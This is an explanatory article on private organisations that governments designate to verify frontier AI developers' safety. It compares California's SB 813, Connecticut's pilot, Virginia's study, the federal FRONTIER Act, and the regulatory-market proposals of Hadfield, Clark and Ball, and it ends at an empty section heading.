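# Private bodies designated by government to oversee advanced AI developers

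## What these bodies are and where the idea came from

Several American laws and bills let a government hand part of the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) to private organisations. The government picks an organisation with the right expertise and gives it official standing. This designated private body then sets technical criteria for the companies that build AI models, checks companies against such criteria, or does both. California's first bill on the subject called such a body a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), and most texts from 2026 call it an independent verification organization (IVO).

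The arrangement has three parties. A government states the goal, such as keeping the risk of a mass-casualty accident acceptably low, and decides which private bodies may pursue it. The private body turns the goal into tests and thresholds and applies them. The developer gives the body access to its models and records and receives a certificate, a report or a list of things to fix.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, proposed what they called a regulatory market. Companies and non-profits would compete to sell oversight to AI developers. Governments would require developers to buy it from one of them, set the outcomes it had to achieve, and regulate the sellers directly. Their worked example was the commercial drone, whose AI model an attacker can fool with doctored inputs.

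No legislature has enacted that design in full. California and Connecticut make participation voluntary for developers. The government also has a smaller role in setting goals in practice than the three-party design suggests. Under section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, and the state's main power is to approve or refuse the application. The closest match to Clark and Hadfield's design is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the very largest developers to retain a federally licensed verifier.

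### How they differ from other overseers

An ordinary auditor works under contract to a company, which pays it and can replace it, and no public authority has to vouch for its competence in AI. A designated private body may also be funded by fees from the companies it assesses, but it has a public status that the government can take away. In California, designation is the only difference between the two. The enacted law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, defines an "AI auditor" as any person, firm, university or non-profit that audits an AI system's internal controls on behalf of someone else. An IVO is an AI auditor that a state agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI.

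The FRONTIER Act also divides auditors from IVOs by task. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenues above $50 million would undergo a yearly compliance audit to check whether they followed the law and their own published safety framework. Developers that spend at least $10 billion and have revenues above $5 billion would also have to retain an IVO for an adequacy assessment, the harder task of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A company that faithfully follows a weak plan can pass the audit and still fail this assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups outside auditors, evaluators and verifiers of every sort under the heading of third-party assessment. Designated private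 bodies are the part of that field with official government recognition.

A standards organisation writes rules and leaves the checking to others. The International Organization for Standardization publishes voluntary standards on matters from quality management to food safety, and separate firms certify companies against them. Governments sometimes turn such standards into law. Clark and Hadfield cite California's rules for garages that repair car air conditioning, which incorporate an equipment standard written by the Society of Automotive Engineers. The state enforces those rules. An IVO, by contrast, may both write the criteria and apply them to a particular company's model.

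When companies regulate themselves, they choose their own aims, and nobody outside has a formal right to hold them to account. In a regulatory market, elected governments set the outcomes, and Clark and Hadfield rest their case on this difference. But if the government merely approves aims that the private body has proposed, and the private body has borrowed them from industry practice, the result could come close to self-regulation.

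A government agency can make binding rules, impose fines and forbid a product. None of these texts would give a private body those powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could order the developer to stop. A Connecticut IVO will be able to suspend its verification of a model, but the model may stay on sale.

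### What became of "multistakeholder"

In discussions of governance, "multistakeholder" describes a body in which several groups with an interest in the outcome, such as companies, independent experts, consumers and civil society, share the decisions. The 2025 version of SB 813 used the word in its title but did little to define it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's hearing, noted that the definition was circular, since an MRO was whatever the state designated as an MRO. The bill did not prescribe a mix of members. An MRO would have had to report each year on its board's make-up and on civil society's representation in its work, and it would have audited itself on both.

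The enacted law's name for these bodies, "independent verification organization", omits the words "multistakeholder" and "regulatory". The drafters' motive can only be inferred, but the new name fits the law's contents better. The stakeholders have moved from the private body to working groups that the state agency must convene, whose members must include AI safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies. The private body is also hardly a regulator, since it can neither bind a developer nor shield it from a lawsuit. Virginia legislators were already using "independent verification organization" in a bill of January 2026, and the sponsors of the Connecticut and federal texts adopted it too. The powers of these bodies differ greatly from one text to another, so a general claim about "IVOs" is of little use unless it is clear which law is meant.

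### Some legal terms

Understanding the bills requires a few terms from tort law, the law of injuries. In California, a person who harms someone through negligence, which means failing to use ordinary care, must generally pay for the harm. The Judiciary Committee's staff gave the usual two reasons for this rule: it compensates the injured, and the threat of having to pay gives everyone else a reason to be careful.

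The standard of care is the level of care a court expects of a defendant. Courts have a century of cases to go on for car drivers but very few for companies that release general-purpose AI models, so neither these companies nor the people they might injure can say with confidence what a court would accept as careful enough. One attraction of a designated private body is that its criteria could supply an answer before an accident. The MRO version of SB 813 went further and would have required a developer to show "heightened care" to earn a certificate.

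Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or company met certain criteria at a certain time, and a company may still trade without it. A licence is permission that the law requires for an activity. Under the federal proposals, verifiers would need a licence, but developers would not need one to train or release a model. Designation under California's SB 813 is weaker than a licence because the law does not stop undesignated firms from auditing AI systems. The state must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any system.

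### From a book to a bill in Congress

The idea draws on Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, which describes how legal systems fall behind a fast-moving global economy. Clark and Hadfield took from it the premise that people will pay for reliable rules, so private suppliers can sometimes profit by providing them, and their paper applied this argument to AI. In April 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opted in, and that those developers get protection from some lawsuits in return. A similar bill was already before the California Senate by then.

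| Text | Who designates or licenses | Must developers take part? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Attorney General | No | Replaced by later amendments |
| California SB 813, final version | Government Operations Agency | No | Signed 9 September 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Nobody yet | No | Law since April 2026; a study |
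| Connecticut Public Act 26-100, section 47 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Enacted; pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
| Great American AI Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Discussion draft of June 2026; its authors then split it up |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post | Yes, for "very large" frontier developers | Introduced 23 July 2026; not passed; under revision |

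No IVO was operating under any of these texts by December 2026. California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to draw up its application requirements and criteria.

SB 813 changed more than any other text on the list. State Senator Jerry McNerney's version of March 2025 gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. Business and plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed it, through the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California. The Senate passed a revised bill in January 2026. The Assembly amended it further, the Senate accepted the amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The final law has no certificates and no such defence. Articles written before September that describe SB 813 as a failure are out of date, though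 they are right about the liability shield. Some summaries are also misleading. For example, GovBuddy, a service that tracks legislation, prints a description of an earlier draft above the enacted text, and that description includes a state AI commission that does not exist.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, though that depends on how one counts, because Connecticut's legislators had passed their pilot in May. They first passed it as part of a broad AI bill, SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Section 47 of a second bill, HB 5222, replaces the SB 5 provision with a substantially similar one, according to the official bill analysis (Connecticut General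 Assembly, 2026). HB 5222 became Public Act 26-100 on 19 May, and its section 47, which allows for up to five IVOs, is the text to consult.

Virginia is the least clear case because two sources describe its law differently. The summary in LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes a full licensing scheme under the state's information technology agency, with an advisory board. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the model, reports that the bill Governor Abigail Spanberger signed only tells the state's Technology and Science Commission to study IVOs. Fathom had an incentive to make the law sound bigger, so its modest account is more believable. The LegiList summary probably describes the bill before it was amended.

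Fathom has been involved at nearly every stage of this history. In 2025 it sponsored SB 813, which in California means it was the outside group promoting the bill. The Judiciary Committee's staff recorded that Fathom thought only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as MROs, and that it counted itself among them. It has since praised the Connecticut pilot and the FRONTIER Act, and it is working with the federal bill's sponsors on revisions. Fathom says that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. That removes one conflict of interest, but Fathom still has a stake in how the law defines a public designation it hopes to hold. Fathom (2026) also says that it "developed and championed" the model. It has clearly championed the model, but the basic design was in print by 2020. Hadfield, who co-authored that design, has endorsed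 the Connecticut pilot in a Fathom press release.

The idea reached Congress as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Under the draft, the IVO would both check compliance and judge adequacy, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft so that each piece could go to the committee responsible for its subject, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no further action as of early September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

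That plan became outdated when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. The bill as introduced would have barred states from imposing their own new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. Its declared targets were three state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety disclosures and incident reports, and an Illinois law adds yearly independent audits from 2028. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,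 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If H.R. 9925 does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and they may well use Trahan's text.

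## The argument for licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark returned to regulatory markets in a longer article, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), published in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. It is the fullest defence of the idea so far. They argue that governments lack the technical means to regulate AI alone, and that industry lacks the democratic standing to do it for them. Clark has a stake in the question because he co-founded Anthropic, a frontier developer that would have to buy the oversight the article recommends.

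### The technical and democratic deficits

The argument starts from what its proponents call the technical deficit, meaning that AI laws lack the detail a developer needs to know whether a system complies. Rules for older products have that detail. Under Canada's toy regulations, for example, a doll fails if its fabric catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels five inches in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written an equivalent test for a "fair" or "robust" AI system. The European Union's AI Act and the American government's voluntary risk framework both call for companies to identify and reduce risks, but neither specifies how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

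Hadfield and Clark do not believe that legislatures can fill this gap with ordinary statutes and regulations, because politics moves more slowly than AI laboratories and the necessary knowledge is missing. Drug regulators can draw on centuries of method and statistics. But machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and people use them in ways their designers never tested, so somebody must first invent ways to predict and constrain their behaviour. If Hadfield and Clark are right, legislatures cannot solve this problem by writing laws faster, because the research has not been done.

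Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to standards organisations. Hadfield and Clark say this creates a democratic deficit, in which private actors who answer to no electorate settle political questions. They do not object to engineers standardising screw threads. The safety standards for steamboat boilers that the private Franklin Institute wrote in 1836 did not need a vote either, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a report on bias in AI, with statistical measures for a matter that judges, juries and legislators decide elsewhere in the economy. Most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public must also pay to read them, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen.

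The standards do not fix the technical deficit either. ISO's main standard for managing AI requires a company to choose its own objectives, such as fairness, and document how it pursues them, which leaves the hard technical decisions to the company. Developers have made real progress on the technical problems, for instance by using human feedback to train models away from harmful answers, but their managers decide how safe a model must be.

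Hadfield and Clark still propose to address both deficits with a regulatory market, in which government sets the outcome and companies must buy oversight from competing private regulators. The outcome may be a number, such as the share of fraudulent payments a bank's system approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents. A regulator must convince the government that its methods achieve the outcome to get a licence, and its clients may switch to a rival regulator. A regulator's authority comes partly from its contracts with clients and partly from the government, which may let it collect fines.

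Requiring developers to buy oversight is meant to create demand for it. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety, and they think guaranteed customers would draw investors and engineers into inventing better oversight. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to find driving behaviour that leads to crashes. The government would compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often, so it would not need to understand the software in every car.

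### What the market needs

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this works only under certain conditions. Each field needs several regulators and enough companies to keep them all in business. Companies must be able to switch regulators easily, and the government may have to cap any one regulator's market share. The regulators must be independent of their clients. Above all, the government must measure results and be willing to revoke a licence, which requires its own funding and technical staff. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the US Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing as examples of what happens when these conditions are not met.

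They concede other limits. After a serious accident, legislators might start dictating methods, and companies would then have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator that politicians could overrule. An extra layer of oversight could make the system more opaque and easier to exploit. Private regulators also cannot create political will where there is none, or reach criminals who run openly released AI models on their own machines. Much of what the system needs does not exist yet. In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto brought together 33 experts to plan a regulatory market. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, the experts found that governments still needed clearer goals and more expertise, and that the market needed licensing systems, insurance and pilot projects.

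The need for enough customers is a particular problem when regulating frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. They also expect government to save effort by supervising perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a government that licensed five regulators for them might save no effort. The argument applies much better to banks, employers and carmakers that use AI than to the companies the FRONTIER Act is aimed at.

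### Ball's opt-in version

Dean Ball borrowed the idea of competing private regulators from Hadfield and Clark and applied it to frontier developers alone. He was a fellow at Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813, when he published his version. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets it out in seven steps:

1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry.
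2. Developers may opt in. A private body certifies those that meet its published standards for safety and security, and audits each of them once a year.
3. A certified developer gains protection from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. A developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence cannot use the protection.
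6. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that neglects its job, for example by ignoring violations.

If a private regulator's licence were revoked, all its clients would lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball intends this as a deterrent. A careful developer would have reason to avoid a lenient regulator, because it could lose its own protection after another client's disaster.

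Ball has other reasons for wanting several bodies. Competition should limit the cost and complexity that rules tend to accumulate over time. It would also let bodies specialise, so that one might oversee start-ups selling AI agents while another wrote standards for models whose weights anyone can download. Ball expects advanced AI to change regulation, with software agents that write tests and monitor compliance, and he would rather have several organisations experiment with this than rely on one.

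Private regulators would certify companies rather than individual models. Legal thresholds usually identify a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Ball points out that such thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from additional training afterwards. Developers also change their models almost weekly, and future models may learn continually. Companies change less, and oversight of a company can cover its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by classifying developers according to revenue and spending. But it still defines a frontier model by a computing threshold, which officials could raise but not lower. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, regards this as a flaw because developers may learn to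 get the same abilities from less computing.

### Why not an agency, or the courts?

Ball objects to a single government regulator mainly because of lobbying. AI companies might capture it, as regulated firms often do, but he worries more about groups that stand to lose business to AI, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies. A general AI regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions. They might, for instance, ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks these are political conflicts that legislators should settle in the open.

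He also complains that agencies adopt new technology slowly, that legislatures underfund them, and that companies are reluctant to trust them with commercial secrets. His example of underfunding is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties support the controls, yet the bureau has too little money and outdated computer systems.

The lobbying argument has some merit, but licensing private bodies mostly shifts the pressure, since interest groups could lobby the commission that grants the licences. Ball would guard against this by keeping the commission's powers narrow. It could judge an applicant's technical ability, but could not write broad rules or consider harms the scheme does not cover.

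Ball also rejects lawsuits as the main way to govern frontier development, though he accepts that they have a place elsewhere. He objects to holding developers liable for what customers do with their models. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and Ball thinks AI will be at least as basic to the economy. Courts often ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, but he thinks this test is unworkable for intelligence, which people can use for almost anything. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards, based on whichever cases came before them. Claimants would also pursue the richest defendant rather than the one most at fault. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model. Someone injured by it would find Anthropic much the easiest company to sue. Only about half of the money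 paid out in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

The telephone comparison is the weakest part of this argument. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with fraud, but a telephone company cannot easily stop its lines from carrying it. Ball himself says elsewhere in the paper that developers should bear some of the cost of misuse, and that it would be unjust to leave police and taxpayers to deal with thousands of AI-enabled frauds a day. He also notes that the law heavily regulates most providers of basic infrastructure in return for protecting them from lawsuits. Under his scheme, a developer could decline regulation but would then remain open to lawsuits. The scheme therefore relies on the threat of lawsuits to make developers join, even though he considers the courts unfit for the job.

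### Where the two versions differ

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes. They can choose and switch regulators but cannot go without one | No. They can remain under ordinary tort law |
| Who sets the goal? | Government, as a number or a principle | Private bodies write the standards; lawmakers might add numerical targets later |
| What must an applicant for a licence show? | That its methods achieve the government's outcomes | That it is independent and technically able to do what it proposes |
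| Which AI does it cover? | Potentially any, including cars, banking and drones | Software from frontier developers |
| What can happen to a developer that falls short? | Fines or new requirements, if the government authorises them | Loss of certification and legal protection |

The most important difference is whether developers must take part. In their first paper, Clark and Hadfield wrote that private regulation of AI should not be "entirely voluntary", because companies that profit from AI should not control the rules. Ball would let developers choose, and he sees their choice as a test of some people's view that the tort system already reduces harm with a lighter touch. Developers who agree with that view can stay out.

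Under an opt-in law, a company will join when it values the legal protection above the cost of compliance, and neither figure includes the full harm its models might do to other people. The developers that most need oversight may have the most to lose by accepting it. An opt-in law is probably easier to pass, which may be why California and Connecticut have one, but it doesn't guarantee the demand for private regulators on which Hadfield and Clark's case for investment depends.

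Ball's version also does much less about the democratic deficit. Private bodies would write the standards, and the government would judge their competence. He would presumably reply that his scheme covers only physical injury and loss of property, where people agree on what counts as harm, as they did about exploding boilers. The model now in circulation combines the two designs. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets the outcomes, as Hadfield and Clark propose, but companies opt in, as in Ball's version. The FRONTIER Act restores mandatory participation for the very largest developers and lets each choose its own verifier.

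### Could a public institute close the technical gap?

Britain and the United States already employ specialists to test advanced models, at the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hadfield and Clark doubt that such bodies are enough. They argue that even if governments could hire top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent new regulatory technology, which is "just not what the public sector is good at". They support this claim mainly by citing Hadfield's earlier book, and do not compare the work of the public institutes with that of private testers.

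Other evidence in the two proposals is less favourable to their case. Ball concedes in a footnote that both institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able experts, and he leaves hiring off his list of problems peculiar to government. Hadfield and Clark's account of China shows that a state can write detailed technical rules quickly. China's general rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a government-authorised standards body had turned them into tests with pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that the tests' effect on the systems is unknown, and they attribute the pace partly to one-party rule. Still, the example weakens the claim that governments cannot write such detailed rules at all.

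CAISI lacks secure funding and, as King points out, has no authority to regulate. An early draft of the federal legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for it. Congress could provide both the authority and the funding, and it could charge developers for the tests, so fee income is not an advantage unique to private regulators. Ball's point about trust is harder to answer, because companies may show a neutral private body what they would hide from an agency that could punish them. Yet under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, every six months, which would leave companies little of that privacy.

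A good public institute could therefore close much of the technical gap for a few frontier developers. It would struggle to do the same for every hospital, bank and employer that uses AI, so the case for recruiting private money and expertise is much stronger there. One theoretical paper, *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), supports the market more generally. In its model, a well-designed regulatory market was better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without slowing down safe companies. But that market also needs a government that can monitor AI companies itself.

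### Can government set the goal and leave the method to others?

Hadfield and Clark's answer to the democratic deficit assumes that setting outcomes involves value choices and choosing methods involves only technical ones. Their facial recognition example shows how hard it is to separate the two. They imagine seven private regulators that all aim at equal treatment of different groups. Three check whether the training data are representative, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks a jury-like panel to judge whether the system's behaviour is fair. Hadfield and Clark observe that no system can satisfy all of the many statistical definitions of fairness. A regulator that picks one therefore decides, at least in part, what fairness means.

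Proponents would reply that the government keeps control through the licence. In their example, one country licenses all seven regulators, another rejects the jury, and a third rejects the checks on training data. Each country can also set its own targets for different groups. Companies still benefit because one regulator may hold licences in several countries, so they don't have to satisfy a separate system in each.

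This is a reasonable answer if officials understand the value choices implicit in each method and the public can see which ones they have accepted. It fails when the stated outcome is vague. A "reasonably low" accident rate, for example, lets whoever applies the principle decide how many accidents are tolerable. Where the law lets an applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk, as Connecticut's does, the state can reject that definition but has not set one itself, though this still gives the public more control than it has over an ISO committee.

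### Better methods or only cheaper ones?

Supporters of a market in private regulators expect competition to improve oversight. In Hadfield and Clark's model, regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because they must all achieve the same government-set outcomes to keep their licences. The market therefore rewards the regulator that meets the standard at the lowest cost. That regulator has no commercial reason to exceed the standard, and if the government cannot tell whether regulators are meeting it, competition may push standards down.

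King is more optimistic and expects developers to avoid verifiers known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a thorough assessment may well be slow and expensive, and a developer could easily hold that against the verifier. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk would have money at stake.

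Bova and his co-authors worked out when a private regulator would benefit from doing its job well. In their model, a regulator first decides whether to spend money on good tools for detecting unsafe development. AI companies see its choice, then decide how safely to work. In the main example, a diligent regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a careless one never does. Diligence costs the regulator one unit of profit. Without help from government, every regulator does best by being careless.

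In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails. Companies behave well under a diligent regulator, so it earns no bounties and stops investing in diligence, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a diligent regulator that deters its clients keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 ahead, while a careless one loses it and ends up with nothing. More generally, when careless regulators catch nobody, the payment must exceed the extra cost of diligence.

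The result shows that a market can reward good methods, but the model leaves out some of the hardest problems. It matches companies with regulators, so companies cannot shop around for a lenient one. It has fifty companies, far more than there are at the frontier of AI development. Its formula for taking back payments assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company the regulator missed. None of the American laws and bills includes such payments. The nearest substitute is the threat to withdraw a licence, which also depends on someone discovering the failure.

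### Payment fraud and weapons

Payment fraud is close to an ideal case. Suppose a government decides that no more than one in a thousand payments approved by banks' AI systems may be fraudulent. It could investigate a random sample of 100,000 such payments from one private regulator's clients. If the regulator were exactly on target, the sample would contain about 100 frauds, and chance would rarely move the count outside 80 to 120. A count of 150 would be strong evidence of failure. The government could repeat this every few months and compare regulators without knowing how their methods worked.

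A government that set private regulators a target for reducing bank fraud would also need to set a limit on inconvenience to customers, because a regulator could reduce fraud simply by making banks block more honest customers. The trade-off between fraud and inconvenience is a value choice, but a government can make it in public and write it down as two numbers. Competition between regulators would then be useful, since a regulator that met both targets at lower cost would have found a better method.

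The private regulator may be unnecessary here. If officials can count the frauds, they can fine the banks directly and let each bank find its own solution. Regulation that sets results and leaves the methods to companies is already common. Hadfield and Clark want an independent regulator to develop the methods because they do not trust companies to pursue public goals with their own technology. A specialist that sees many banks' payments might also notice patterns that no single bank could. These advantages would make regulation more efficient, especially for small banks, but they do not show that a private regulator is needed.

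A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a much harder case, and Hadfield and Clark chose it as their detailed example for frontier AI. The government would first announce when it would license red-teaming companies and when developers must have a contract with one. Each applicant would then have to show an expert group that its tests justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not use a model to help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and add more specific requirements or measurements over time. Hadfield and Clark expect existing non-profit testers such as METR and Apollo Research either to attract more philanthropic money or to become for-profit start-ups and look for investors.

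Here there are, fortunately, almost no outcomes to count, and a year without an attack would be very little evidence of which regulator had done its job. The expert group would have to judge the tests themselves, so it would be supervising methods rather than outcomes and would need much the same knowledge as the regulators it licensed. It would also make the main value choice, how much risk of mass death is acceptable, unless elected officials set a numerical limit. One advantage is that the tests must keep up with state-of-the-art attacks, so regulators would have to meet a higher standard as attackers improved.

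Government could still catch a careless regulator by attacking a sample of the models that regulator had approved. Hadfield and Clark suggest similar checks for drones. For weapons risks, this would require specialists with access to the models and to secret information about threats, and CAISI and the UK institute are the obvious places to employ them. Private regulators, which were meant to make up for government's lack of expertise, would then depend on government experts. Since there are only a few developers to check, a government that had built such a team might reasonably ask it to do all the oversight.

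## Designation: how a government chooses the bodies

Designation is the official act by which a government recognizes a private assessor, and it may give the assessor's work legal effect. A developer in Connecticut will be able to present its verification in court in some injury cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could meet its legal duty only by retaining a licensed body. Designation makes the least legal difference in California. Under the enacted text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in court, whether or not an IVO carried it out.

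A government designating such bodies has to settle who decides, what an applicant must submit, what officials must find before approving it, and how long approval lasts.

| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, enacted | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with advice from expert panels | Department of Consumer Protection |
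| Test for approval | The plan ensures "acceptable mitigation of risk" | Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 | Applicant is independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan is adequate | None, except that the applicant must be an independent third party |
| How many bodies | At least one | No number | No number | At most five |
| How long approval lasts | Three years, then a new application | No fixed term | No fixed term | Until the pilot ends on 31 March 2031 |

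### Who decides

California's bill at first had the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, designate the bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the office lacked the technical expertise the job required. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted that several other groups doubted both the office's resources and its ability to judge the technical parts of an applicant's plan. Their concern was reasonable because the Attorney General would have had to decide, for example, whether an applicant had a rigorous way of testing models for help with biological weapons. In April 2025 Senator McNerney agreed to amendments under which the Attorney General would write regulations on the minimum contents of a plan, with input from stakeholders, and could charge fees to cover the office's costs, but the amendments did not provide the office with engineers.

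The January 2026 version of the bill gave the decision to a new state commission, according to the Senate's floor analysis. By the summer the commission had seven seats: two for AI businesses of different sizes, and one each for an academic, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the head of the state accountancy board and the Attorney General. The Chamber of Commerce then complained that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. In July, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft the standards for it.

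The final law has working groups but no commission. The Government Operations Agency makes the decisions, and the working groups help it choose standards and write criteria. They have no role in judging individual applicants, so the law still does not guarantee that anyone with technical knowledge will examine an application. It will be up to the agency to hire such people.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks to advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences, but leaves their make-up to later regulations. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced, was more specific. It proposed an advisory council of up to 12 people, all qualified to assess applicants' plans. Members could not work for or own shares in an AI company, could not join an AI company or an IVO for a year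 after leaving, and would have received only their expenses. The restrictions are sensible protections against conflicts of interest, but few people who understand frontier models could accept these terms.

Connecticut gave the task to a consumer protection department that also enforces the state's cannabis laws. The Connecticut General Assembly requires the department to run the pilot "within available appropriations", so the law provides no new money. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the simpler job of enrolling AI auditors and receiving complaints about them, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which examined an early version of that bill. Connecticut is a smaller state and will approve five bodies at most, but judging whether an assessor's methods work takes scarcer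 skills than keeping a list of auditors. Its department may end up checking whether applications are complete rather than whether they are sound.

### What the applicant submits

In every design, the applicant writes the main document, which is a plan or a description of methods. SB 813's first version required ten elements, including an approach to auditing, an approach to particular dangers such as cyberattacks and model theft, and a rule for when an updated model would need a new certificate. The enacted law requires much less: the applicant's qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's criteria, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check this information.

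Connecticut asks applicants for the most detail about outcomes. For each risk it proposes to cover, an applicant must define an acceptable level, choose a measure, set a target, name the data behind the target and explain how it will keep checking. An applicant that wanted to verify chatbots used by teenagers might propose that no more than one in 10,000 test conversations should contain encouragement of self-harm. It would have to justify that figure, describe the test conversations and explain how often it would repeat them. These requirements make applications easier to compare and give the state a standard to hold an IVO to later. Targets are much harder to set for rare catastrophes because there is little data to base them on.

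The FRONTIER Act bill defines acceptable risk, so applicants would not have to define it themselves. They would describe how they would judge a developer's safeguards, how they would prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, and how they would keep up with changes in the technology. They would also have to list their experts' qualifications and any subcontractors.

The first version of SB 813 prohibited the Attorney General from modifying a plan. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought this restricted the office too much. The rule had some merit, since it kept officials from gradually writing the technical standards themselves, and an applicant could presumably revise a rejected plan and try again. But it meant the Attorney General could only approve or reject a plan that was strong on cyberattacks and weak on biology. The bill also let an applicant tailor its plan to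 one part of the market without confining it to that part once approved, so a body approved for its knowledge of medical software could have certified self-driving cars.

Virginia's bill dealt with both problems. The state would have licensed an applicant only for the risks its plan adequately addressed, and each licence would have named those risks and any market segments it covered. None of this became law. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* confirms Fathom's account that legislators reduced the scheme to a study, due by 1 November 2026. If the study recommends a framework for IVOs, it must also cover whether licensing is feasible and which agency could manage it.

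### What officials must find

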